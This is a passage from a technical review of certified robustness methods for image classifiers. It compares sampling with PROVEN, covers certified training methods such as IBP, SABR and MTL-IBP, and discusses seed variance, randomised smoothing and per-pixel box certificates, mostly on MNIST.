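Some of the PROVEN radii in the 2020 comparison appear to be listed under the wrong failure probability. For all nine networks with tanh, sigmoid or arctan units, the radii that Anderson and Sojoudi list under p = 0.001 are identical to those that Weng and colleagues give for a 99.99% guarantee, which is p = 0.0001. The radii for p = 0.25 and p = 0.5 also match between the two papers, with the correct labels. Anderson and Sojoudi most likely copied these rows from the earlier paper and misread one heading by a factor of ten.

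The mistake makes PROVEN look slightly worse than it is, because a looser guarantee allows a larger radius. The effect is at most 4% on these nine networks, because PROVEN's radius at p = 0.001 must lie between its radii at p = 0.0001 and p = 0.25, which differ by no more than that. Correcting the mistake would still leave the 63-fold ratio for the tanh network above 60.

If the rows were copied, the sampled radii beside them probably come from a different set of ten images. Using different images could change a ratio by 10% or more, but not by a factor of ten.

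The ReLU rows contain a smaller discrepancy. For 2 × [20], both papers report a CROWN radius of 0.02746, but PROVEN's radius in Anderson and Sojoudi's comparison is 0.04864, about 1% below the 0.04912 that Weng and colleagues obtained for the stricter guarantee. A looser guarantee can't produce a smaller radius on the same images. The difference matters only as another sign that the columns don't all describe the same images.

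### The case against worst-case tools

None of these corrections brings the ratio close to 1. Anderson and Sojoudi conclude broadly from results like these that adapting worst-case techniques to random noise gives overly conservative bounds, and that sampling is better where a small risk is tolerable. They regard random noise and adversarial attack as separate problems that need separate methods, and acknowledge that a certificate for random noise may fail completely against an adversary.

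They start from applications in control and finance, where engineers usually model measurement errors and disturbances as random. Some of these disturbances have no upper limit but are very unlikely to be large, so requiring a guarantee to cover the worst case would make any guarantee impossible. The International Organization for Standardization's guide on safety similarly treats absolute safety as unattainable and aims for tolerable risk. An engineer with that aim needs to know how likely a failure is, rather than a proof about the single worst image in a cube, however accurate.

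The exact radii for the small networks are the best evidence for this view, because they contain no error from linear bounds. On 2 × [20], even a perfect worst-case verifier could certify a radius of only about 0.07, while the sampling method certifies that noise within a radius of 0.35 causes a failure less than one time in a thousand. The comparison with PROVEN is weaker evidence because it only shows that one set of linear bounds becomes useless on deep networks, and tighter bounds or splitting into cases would give better results. Anderson and Sojoudi also overstate when they write that PROVEN fails at radii larger than the certified worst-case radius. In their results for 2 × [1024], the worst-case radius is 0.032, but PROVEN still guarantees a positive average margin at 0.05.

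Sampling was also faster than PROVEN. On a laptop, one sampling test of the 3 × [1024] network at p = 0.001 took about 2 seconds, compared with 2.5 to 3 seconds for PROVEN. At p = 0.1, the test took about 0.015 seconds because 251 samples were enough. Sampling's advantage in radius also held on colour photographs. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, PROVEN's guaranteed margin was already negative at a radius of 0.003, while the smallest sampled margin had barely changed at 0.01.

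The user gives up some protection against being wrong about the noise. Anderson and Sojoudi state that the guarantee requires independent samples from the distribution the network will be used on. They suggest a modified version for cases where the true distribution is one of a known, finite set. PROVEN's wider coverage gives some protection here, but on a network that behaves linearly it accounts for a factor of only about √3 in radius, which is small compared with 44.

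Anderson and Sojoudi also use worst-case tools in their own method. To sample faster from deep networks, they replace the later layers with linear bounds and run only the early layers exactly. They tested this at a noise radius of 0.1 on networks with random weights, 10 inputs and up to 25 layers. It cut sampling time by up to nearly two orders of magnitude, with what they describe as a minimal loss in the guaranteed margin. The loss could be much larger on a trained MNIST network, where the same kind of bound had already failed by a radius of 0.05.

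## How much of a certified radius comes from the network rather than the method?

Changing the network can affect the certified radius as much as changing the method. Fast linear methods certify mean radii of about 0.01 to 0.03 on most ordinarily trained MNIST networks. Researchers test networks trained specifically for certification at fixed radii of 0.1 and 0.3, where the best networks have certified accuracies of about 98.5% and 94%, respectively.

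Bosman and colleagues' measurements showed that the true radii of ordinary networks are usually well below 0.1, so no verifier could get such scores from one. Ordinary training does little to enlarge these radii, because it reduces a loss computed only at the training images. That loss is close to zero once the network classifies those images confidently, even if the margin falls steeply nearby.

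### A large true radius that nobody can prove

Training on attacked images increases the true radius but doesn't make it easy to prove. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million parameters this way for *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods. The network still classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, at a radius of 0.1. But the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to show that the certified accuracy is zero (if it were 26%, ten failures in a row would still happen one time in 20), but it is clearly far below 98.97%.

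The size of the network contributes to the difficulty, since Tjeng and colleagues' verifier coped with a much smaller network trained on attacked images.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks with the same seven-layer design. The first was trained only on attacked images and had the results given above. The second was trained for certification. Under AutoAttack it classified 98.55% of the images correctly, slightly fewer than the first network, and the verifier α,β-CROWN certified 98.53%. Training for certification therefore raised certified accuracy from roughly zero to almost the highest value possible given the attack results, while measured resistance to attack hardly changed.

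### Training on a bound

Certified training uses a verifier's bound as the quantity to improve. The usual training loss for one image is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−g_i)),

where g_i is the margin against rival i and the sum covers all nine rivals. The loss falls as the margins grow. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each g_i with t_i, the lowest margin that the interval bounds allow anywhere in the cube:

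L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−t_i)).

No margin in the cube can be below t_i, so L_IBP is an upper bound on the loss at the worst image in the cube. Training on attacked images uses a lower bound on that loss, namely the loss at the worst image the attack finds.

The two-pixel network from the earlier sections shows how this training changes a certified radius. Suppose training can adjust the weight v of the second pixel, so that the margin is

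g(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + v·x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − v·x₂).

The original network has v = 1. For any v from 0 to 1, the smallest margin in the cube is 2 − 2r, so the true radius is always 1. The interval bound is 2 − 2(1 + v)r, which improves as v falls. Training on this bound would push v towards 0, where both interval and linear bounds certify a radius of 1, up from 0.5 and 2/3 respectively. The certified radius grows by 100% with interval bounds and 50% with linear bounds, even though the true radius stays the same.

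The cost is that the network no longer uses the second pixel. On real images, giving up such features can reduce ordinary accuracy.

### Why a loose bound trains well

Training with linear bounds has often produced worse networks than training with interval bounds, even though linear bounds are usually tighter. Mao and colleagues cite studies that attribute this to how tighter bounds can change abruptly when the weights change slightly.

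CROWN's rule for choosing the lower line, for example, can make the bound jump. When an undecided unit's interval is almost symmetric around zero, a tiny change in the weights can switch the line's slope from 0 to 1. On the modified two-pixel network used earlier to compare slopes, this lowers the bound from about 2 − 2r to about 2 − 3r, or from about 0.4 to about −0.4 at r = 0.8. Training takes small steps in a direction that should improve the loss, and such a jump can make a step useless or harmful. Interval bounds have no jumps of this kind.

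Training can also remove much of the looseness, as it did when v fell to 0. A network trained with interval bounds has few undecided units, so even a crude method can analyse it well. In the *CTBENCH* experiments at a radius of 0.1, a network trained this way had about a third as many units that switched on or off within the cube as one trained with a strong form of adversarial training. In a network trained with interval bounds on CIFAR-10 colour photographs, random sampling showed that at least 0.97% of the units were undecided, and the interval bounds showed that at most 1.26% were.

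Training can push a network towards tighter interval bounds than it needs. At a radius of 0.1, the MNIST networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds. At 0.3, the relationship was less clear, and all the networks needed much tighter bounds. Newer training methods therefore let the user reduce the pressure to tighten them.

### SABR and MTL-IBP

SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) computes the interval loss over a smaller cube. It first runs an attack to find a bad image, then places a cube of radius λr around that image, with λ between 0 and 1. If the small cube would stick out of the original one, SABR moves its centre inwards. The loss is

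L_SABR = L_IBP computed over B(x′, λr),

where x′ is the centre and no pixel of x′ differs from the original image by more than (1 − λ)r. With λ = 1 this is ordinary interval training, and with λ = 0 it is training on attacked images.

MTL-IBP keeps the full cube and takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − τ)·L_attack + τ·L_IBP, with τ between 0 and 1.

On the original two-pixel network at r = 0.3, the smallest margin in the cube is 1.4, which gives a loss of 0.22. The interval bound is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.37. MTL-IBP with τ = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.30. With λ = 0.4, SABR's small cube has a radius of 0.12 and its centre has x₁ = 0.18. The interval bound over this cube is 1.16, which gives a loss of 0.27.

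Both losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because SABR covers only part of the cube and MTL-IBP gives weight to an attack that may have missed the worst image. A low training loss is therefore not a certificate, but the final result is still valid because a verifier checks the trained network over the full cube.

For MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues used λ = 0.4 and τ = 0.02. At 0.3 they used λ = 0.8 and τ = 0.5, so the larger radius required much more weight on the interval bounds. For the test at 0.1, they trained all networks at a radius of 0.2. Even a weight of 2% has a large effect. MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 98.37% at 0.1, compared with roughly zero for training on attacks alone.

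AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack part of this average. It first trains a teacher network on attacked images. The network to be certified then learns to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean versions, while the interval loss keeps it easy to verify.

### MNIST scores at 0.1 and 0.3

The table gives the seven-layer network's clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged images) and certified accuracy. Each pair of figures comes from a separate network trained for that radius. TAPS is another mixed method, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

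| Training | Clean (0.1) | Certified at 0.1 | Clean (0.3) | Certified at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 99.47% | about 0 | 99.43% | about 0 |
| IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.54% | 93.80% |
| SABR | 99.08% | 98.40% | 98.66% | 93.68% |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.37% | 98.74% | 93.90% |
| TAPS | 99.16% | 98.52% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.85% | 93.98% |

The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, and the rest come from Mao and colleagues. An ordinarily trained network of this design has a clean accuracy of 99.50%, so training for certification lowers clean accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point.

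A better verifier could add little to these scores. The TAPS network still classified 98.58% of the images correctly under attack at 0.1, so at most six more images out of 10,000 could be certified. At 0.3 the limit is 71 more. On wide ordinary networks, a better verifier could improve much more on the results of the fast linear methods.

Most of the differences between the certified training methods are also small. AD-CERT leads TAPS by one image at 0.1 and three images at 0.3. Mao and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds and found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.21 percentage points (3 to 21 images). TAPS's average lead over IBP at 0.1, about 25 images, is larger than any of these standard deviations, but at 0.3 their averages are 8 images apart.

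The choice of verifier can also change whether a few images are certified. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, while the *CTBENCH* scores come from another complete verifier, MN-BaB. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with a third verifier on a CIFAR-10 network, 15 of 10,000 images were certified by only one of the two.

Some images are difficult for every network. Six networks trained with different certified methods all had certificates at 0.3 for 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none had one for 452. If the networks had failed independently, we would expect almost no images to be uncertified by all six. The number of difficult images in a sample of a few hundred could therefore raise or lower every method's score together.

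### Networks that can only change slowly

Another way to get large certified radii is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum and ReLU with a distance:

u(x) = max_j |x_j − w_j| + b.

Each unit stores a list of values w and outputs the infinity-norm distance between w and its input, which is the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. If no input changes by more than r, none of these differences changes by more than r, so neither does the largest. The same is true in every later layer, so no class score can change by more than r.

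The correct class's score can fall by at most r and any other class's score can rise by at most r, so the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class can shrink by at most 2r. The classification therefore can't change at any radius below half the margin. An image with a margin of 0.7 has a certified radius of 0.35, and computing it takes one run of the network. This formula wouldn't work on an ordinary network, where multiplying all the scores by ten would increase every margin tenfold without changing any classifications.

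Requiring the absolute weights into each unit of a ReLU network to add up to at most 1 also limits the network's rate of change, but it restricts what the network can represent. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied simple tasks on black-and-white images, such as deciding whether any pixel is white. A suitable classifier can have a radius of 0.5 on every image in such a task. They proved that for some sets of images with d pixels, no network restricted in this way can certify a radius above 1/(2d) on all of them. With 784 pixels, that is about 0.0006. For example, a restricted network can compute the average of the pixels, but when one pixel of an all-black image turns white, the average rises by only 1/784, while the maximum rises by 1.

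SortNet generalises the distance network. Each unit shifts its inputs, takes their absolute values, sorts these from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum. The k-th largest value has weight (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. With ρ = 0, only the largest value counts and the unit is a distance unit. To avoid sorting during training, each unit drops each absolute value with probability ρ and takes the largest remaining one. On average, this equals the weighted sum.

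The distance network had a certified accuracy of 92.64% on MNIST at 0.3, or 93.09% with a small conventional network added at the end. SortNet reached 93.40% at 0.3 and 98.14% at 0.1. These scores are slightly below those of the best ReLU networks in the table above. The half-margin certificate also leaves some room for improvement, since an attack on the plain distance network left 94.71% of the images correctly classified, about two percentage points more than the certificate guaranteed.

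Comparing SortNet with a ReLU network can only show which complete system scores better. The architecture, training and certificate all differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the certification method.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds and otherwise identical settings. They used ordinary training and stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, allowing five minutes per image.

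| Radius | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because of the stopping rule. The differences in certified accuracy weren't due to the choice of images. When Le and Cao split the images in half, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 at every radius.

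The variation looks less extreme when expressed as a radius. Around 0.007, mean certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 between networks, or about 14% of 0.007. Certified accuracy exaggerates this difference because it falls most steeply around 0.007. All ten networks would probably have scored near 100% at a radius of 0.001 and near zero at 0.1.

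Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of the spread. At a radius of 0.007, the usual formula for a normal distribution puts the standard deviation between about 20 and 50 points. The results count only completed proofs, so some of the variation may come from how quickly the verifier could analyse each network rather than from the true radii. The scale of the radius is also uncertain, because Le and Cao normalised the pixels and don't state whether the radius applies before or after that step. If it applies after division by the usual 0.3081, a radius of 0.007 is about 0.002 on the original scale.

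Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which were at most 9.85 points, and concluded that such improvements are likely to be unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because many of those papers trained their networks for certification, and the *CTBENCH* standard deviations for such training on MNIST are at most 0.21 points, more than 100 times smaller than 28.9. Le and Cao's recommendation to report the uncertainty is still sound, since an improvement of 0.1 points could easily be due to the seed even after certified training.

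The finding applies more directly to comparisons between ordinary networks. Different seeds could explain a 10% difference in mean certified radius between two papers that use networks of the same shape, but not a 44-fold difference between two methods on the same network.

### One tuned setting for each method

Most training methods have settings, such as λ and τ, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper usually reports one combination of settings, and the result depends partly on how thorough the search for that combination was.

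Plain interval training on MNIST at radius 0.3 had a published certified accuracy of 93.10%, compared with 93.62% for the best newer methods. Mao and colleagues ran plain interval training in their own code and got 93.18% with the published settings and 93.80% after further tuning. They also tuned the newer methods, and the best reached 93.95%. The newer methods' advantage shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

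Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that even a well-tuned single result can mislead, because it reflects only one trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's front contains every setting for which no other tested setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method, they tried 300 settings chosen by an optimisation program, ranked them with fast incomplete verifiers, and ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of the best.

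The biggest corrections were on their main benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the larger photograph set Tiny ImageNet. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP, which trains with both interval and linear bounds, had a clean accuracy of 67.60% and a certified accuracy of 57.11% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The new search found a setting that raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%, so the older result had made the method look much weaker than it was.

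Kaulen and colleagues report MNIST results only in an appendix and only at a radius of 0.3. IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contributed to the combined front and nearly tied. One setting of plain IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy and 98.52% clean accuracy, while one setting of SABR reached 93.43% and 98.77%. A paper that reported only these two results could present either method as better, depending on whether it emphasised certified or clean accuracy. The IBP setting also certified two more images than AD-CERT, although interval training dates from 2018 and has only been refined since. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that training methods based on interval bounds have reached a barrier on this benchmark.

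The search behind these fronts trained each setting only once, so a lucky seed could put a setting on a front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. They also chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice that makes the scores too optimistic. On CIFAR-10, choosing settings on separate images gave almost uniformly worse fronts. They did not repeat this check on MNIST.

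### Separating the method from the network

A certifier's results can depend on how the network was trained. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) reports results for one certifier, based on linear programming, at a radius of 0.1 on two MNIST networks with the same architecture. The certifier reached 42% on the network trained with a semidefinite bound and 88% on the one trained with a linear programming bound. Because the certifier was the same, the 46-point difference comes from the networks.

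An experiment that isolates the effect of the certification method must run two methods on the same weights and images, with the same radius, rival classes and pixel range, and repeat this on several networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) does this to compare α,β-CROWN with SOCP-cert, a verifier whose relaxation includes constraints on sums of squares. It tests both on the same 300 images at a radius of 0.2, using four MNIST networks that had been trained for certification at a radius of 0.3 by different methods.

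| Training | α,β-CROWN | SOCP-cert | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 81.67% | 83.33% | 86.00% |
| CROWN-IBP | 87.33% | 88.33% | 90.00% |
| DeepPoly | 86.67% | 88.00% | 90.33% |
| Dual bound | 61.00% | 61.67% | 62.67% |

Changing the verifier raised certified accuracy by 0.67 to 1.67 points, or two to five images, on each of the four networks, while changing the network altered it by up to 27 points. Across the four networks, α,β-CROWN left 37 cases that were neither certified nor broken by the attack, and SOCP-cert reduced this number by 14. If each verifier had used its own random 300 images, sampling error would have been about three points for most of these networks, enough to hide the verifier's gain. The gain also depends on the time allowed, because α,β-CROWN can certify more images if it runs longer.

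Using several networks matters because a verifier's advantage may exist on only some of them. Mao and colleagues ran three verification methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255:

| Training | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verifier | Not broken by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
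| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

A complete verifier adds less than two points to interval bounds on the first network, but almost 64 on the third. Interval bounds look nearly perfect on the first network because its training had already removed most of their looseness. An evaluator who tested only that network would underestimate how much a complete verifier can add.

Anderson and Sojoudi's comparison of sampling with PROVEN meets this standard for the weights and the number of networks, but probably not for the images.

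## Can radii from smoothed classifiers and unequal pixel bounds be put on the same scale?

Papers on randomised smoothing often certify radii of 1 or more, while complete verifiers prove mean radii of about 0.05 for ordinary MNIST networks. These radii are measured in different norms and for different classifiers. Other papers give every pixel its own bound and measure the resulting box by its volume. Some of these results can be converted into infinity-norm radii, but the conversion usually works in only one direction and loses much of the certified region.

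### A vote under noise

In randomised smoothing, an old network labels many noisy copies of an image, and the new classifier answers with the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. Let q be the probability that the old network gives a noisy copy the winning label. If q is above one half, the new classifier gives the same answer for every image within a straight-line distance of

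R = σ·Φ⁻¹(q),

where a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(q) with probability q. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99865, Φ⁻¹(q) is 3 and R is 1.5.

When an attacker moves the image by a distance t, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all base classifiers with the same q, the proof uses the one that would lose the most votes, which has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − t/σ), which reaches one half at t = R.

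This worst-case certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.75, the radius is 0.34 even though the old network misclassifies a quarter of those copies and may also misclassify the clean image.

Nobody can compute q exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on q. They set the certificate error β to 0.001. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000) = 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.8σ. Raising this limit to 5σ would take about 24 million copies. When the classifier is used, its vote also relies on samples, and an attacker who stays within R may be able to bring the vote so close to a tie that the program declines to answer.

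The formula above assumes that all the losing votes go to one rival. If the runner-up's probability is q₂, the full formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula can certify an image even when q is below one half. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, it gives a radius of 0.58σ, while the simple formula gives no certificate. Two papers could therefore report different radii for the same classifier and noise because they used different formulas.

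The proof also requires the same σ for every image. Some researchers choose σ separately for each image to enlarge its radius, but a neighbouring image may then get a different σ and so a different vote. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives an example in which this procedure produces an invalid radius.

### From the 2-norm to the infinity norm

In MNIST's 784 dimensions, the corners of a cube of radius r lie 28r from its centre, so a 2-norm radius of R guarantees an infinity-norm radius of R/28. For R = 1.5 this is 0.054, about the same as the true infinity-norm radius of an ordinary MNIST network.

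In the other direction, an infinity-norm radius of r guarantees a 2-norm radius of r, but not 28r, because a change with a 2-norm of r can't move any pixel by more than r. Converting a radius to the other norm and back therefore divides it by 28.

Vote shares alone can't certify an infinity-norm radius larger than R/28. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change with Euclidean length greater than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would make the smoothed classifier change its prediction. A cube that extends more than R/28 from the image in each pixel includes such changes, because its corners are farther than R from the image.

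The smoothed classifier's true infinity-norm radius may still be larger than the converted one. The difference can be calculated exactly for a linear classifier with two classes and weight vector w. Smoothing doesn't change its answers, and the Gaussian certificate gives its exact 2-norm radius, m/‖w‖₂, for an image with margin m. The converted radius is then m/(28‖w‖₂), and the true infinity-norm radius is m/‖w‖₁. These are equal if all 784 weights have the same magnitude, but the true radius is 28 times larger if the classifier uses only one pixel. With about 200 equally weighted pixels, which roughly matched Franceschi and colleagues' linear MNIST classifier, the true radius is about twice the converted one.

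The MNIST images limit how large the mean converted radius can be. The pixel mean and standard deviation (0.1307 and 0.3081) imply that the squares of an image's pixels add up to 88 on average. Pixels are never negative, so the squared distance between two images is at most the sum of their two totals, or about 176 on average. If we pair off images of different digits, the average distance between the two images in a pair is therefore at most √176 ≈ 13.3. The certified balls around these two images can't overlap, so the mean 2-norm radius is at most about 6.6 and the mean converted radius at most 0.24.

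Networks trained for the infinity norm already do better than this. The best certify about 94% of test images at a radius of 0.3, so their mean certified radius is at least 0.28. No smoothed classifier could match that by converting a 2-norm radius, however well the underlying network handled noise.

### Smoothing with uniform noise

Smoothing with noise from a cube avoids the change of norm but gives much smaller radii. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, work out the case where every pixel's noise is uniform between −b and b. For an image with d pixels, the certified infinity-norm radius is

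r = 2b(1 − (1.5 − q)^(1/d)).

The formula comes from the overlap between the noise cubes around the original and attacked images. If an attacker moves every pixel by r, the cubes share a fraction (1 − r/(2b))^d of their volume. In the worst case, every vote in the part of the original cube outside the overlap was for the winning class, and every vote in the newly covered part is for a rival. The winning class keeps its majority as long as q minus the fraction of the original cube outside the overlap is above one half.

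With 784 pixels, a small change to every pixel moves the cube off a large share of its original volume. Even if the vote is unanimous and b = 1, the certified radius is only 0.0018, less than half a grey level. Lee and colleagues call this radius "inadequate" and use the example mainly to illustrate their method. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that the radius uniform smoothing can certify from vote shares is always less than 2b/d, or 0.0026 here.

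A random-noise radius can be far larger than a worst-case radius. Anderson and Sojoudi certified a mean random-noise radius of 0.57 for a 4 × [1024] network. Suppose a network assigns an image to any wrong class for at most 0.1% of uniform noise draws of that size. If the same noise is used for smoothing, the worst-case radius of the smoothed classifier's majority vote is about 0.001.

Gaussian noise gives a much larger converted radius than uniform noise with the same standard deviation. Uniform noise with b = 0.57 has a standard deviation of 0.33. Gaussian noise with that standard deviation and q = 0.999 gives a 2-norm radius of 1.02 and a converted radius of 0.036, about 36 times the converted radius for uniform noise. Assuming the same q for both is reasonable because Kumar and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the shape of the noise hardly affected accuracy when its standard deviation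 was fixed.

They also show that other noise can't improve much on this. For a family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, their upper limit on the infinity-norm radius is

(2σ/√d)·(√ln(1/(1 − q)) + √ln(1/q₂)).

At q = 0.999 and q₂ = 0.001, this radius is 3.4 times the converted Gaussian radius. Both have √d in the denominator, so certified radii from this family shrink as the number of pixels increases, unless the noise also increases.

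These limits apply to what anyone can prove from vote shares at one image. They don't limit the smoothed classifier's true radius, and they don't apply to random-noise radii. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) also estimate how quickly the vote share changes as the image changes. They prove that with Gaussian noise, knowing all the derivatives at one image would determine the vote share everywhere, so the limits don't apply to certificates that use derivatives. In practice they estimate only the first derivatives. This increased the infinity-norm radii on CIFAR-10 but didn't remove the practical problem, because higher derivatives are harder to estimate from samples.

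### The average certified radius

Many smoothing papers rank classifiers by their average certified radius, a mean radius that counts misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this average. They examined ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven based that claim on the average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

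Their first objection is that a useless classifier can get a high score. A classifier that always gives the same answer wins every vote unanimously, so its radius on images of that class grows without limit as the number of samples increases. They compare this classifier with one that labels 90% of each image's noisy copies correctly, using two equally common classes, σ = 1 and β = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | 90% right on every image |
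|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice although neither classifier does. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier always stays ahead.

The average also gives too much weight to easy images. With 100,000 copies, raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to an image's radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by training a network that dropped hard images partway through and concentrated on easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its average radius was 0.760, compared with 0.562 for plain training on noisy images and 0.757 for the best earlier method. But it classified only 59.3% of the test images correctly, compared with 68.7% for plain training. At a radius of 1, its certified accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 23.7% for plain training. The average radius alone does not show that the network's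 advantage at large radii came with a loss of accuracy.

They recommend reporting either certified accuracy at several radii, with the best σ for each, or the whole distribution of q. The distribution lets readers work out results for other sample sizes.

Part of this criticism also applies to mean radii from ordinary verifiers. Suppose a classifier labels every MNIST image as a 1. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, its radius is 1 on every image of a 1 and 0 on all other images. If the ten digits are equally common, its mean radius is 0.1, which is higher than the mean for any of the 12 ordinary networks that Bosman and colleagues measured on test images. However, a radius that a verifier computes from the weights doesn't depend on the number of samples.

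### A different bound for each pixel

Liu and colleagues replace the cube with a box in which pixel j may change by up to r_j. They look for the box with the largest volume, which means maximising

log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r₇₈₄

while a lower bound on the margin against every rival stays above a small positive number. They compute this bound with parallel lines around each unit, as Fast-Lin does, and use interval bounds wherever those are tighter.

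Bisection can find a cube's single radius, but a box has 784 unknown radii r_j. The program therefore computes how each r_j affects the margin bounds and adjusts all the r_j together. It uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty to the objective when a box violates the margin constraints and updates the penalty after each round. If the final box violates the constraints, the program shrinks every side by 1% at a time until the box satisfies them. The certificate is therefore valid even if the search doesn't find the largest box.

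Suppose a linear classifier with two pixels has margin 2 − 4x₁ − x₂ and the original image is (0, 0). The largest certified square has a radius of 2/5 = 0.4. If each pixel can have a different bound, the certified box with the largest area has r₁ = 0.25 and r₂ = 1, which gives each pixel half of the margin. The box's area is 1, compared with 0.64 for the square, but the first pixel's bound is 0.25 instead of 0.4. An attacker can change the classification by increasing both pixels by just over 0.4, whichever shape the evaluator reports.

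The same thing happens with any number of pixels. For a linear classifier, the largest box has r_j = m/(784·|w_j|), so its smallest bound is below the cube's radius unless all the weights have equal size. For a network, a certified box's smallest bound cannot exceed the true radius, because the box contains a cube whose radius is that bound.

Unequal pixel bounds form a box, while equal bounds form a cube. To compare the two, Liu and colleagues use the geometric mean of the box's 784 bounds, which is the radius of a cube with the same volume. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the MNIST results below are half their published values to match a scale from 0 to 1.

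| Hidden layers | Training | Cube radius | Geometric mean of box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 units | ordinary | 0.0148 | 0.0175 | 1.18 |
| 3 of 100 units | attacked images | 0.0346 | 0.0839 | 2.43 |
| 3 of 300 units | ordinary | 0.0155 | 0.0175 | 1.13 |
| 3 of 300 units | attacked images | 0.0254 | 0.0702 | 2.77 |
| 3 of 500 units | ordinary | 0.0160 | 0.0180 | 1.13 |
| 3 of 500 units | attacked images | 0.0218 | 0.0584 | 2.68 |

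The cube and the box use the same bounding method, so the ratio measures the effect of the shape. The ratio is much larger for the networks trained on attacked images, probably because they ignore more pixels. On one image, such a network had bounds of up to 0.2 for some pixels, about seven times its cube radius. A network that Liu and colleagues trained to tell 1s from 7s had small bounds around the horizontal stroke that distinguishes a 7.

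The shape of the box also depends more on the network than on the image. For the networks with 300 units per layer, the pixel bounds for pairs of test images had an average cosine similarity of 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after training on attacked images, where 1 means identical proportions. Two random lists of positive numbers would have a similarity of about 0.75. Boxes are therefore useful for finding which pixels a network relies on, even where they do not increase its worst-case radius.

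The margin bound limits the size of these boxes as it limits the size of cubes. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) combines a similar search with a separate robustness verifier that checks the candidate boxes, so a more accurate verifier can improve the search.

### Why volume exaggerates

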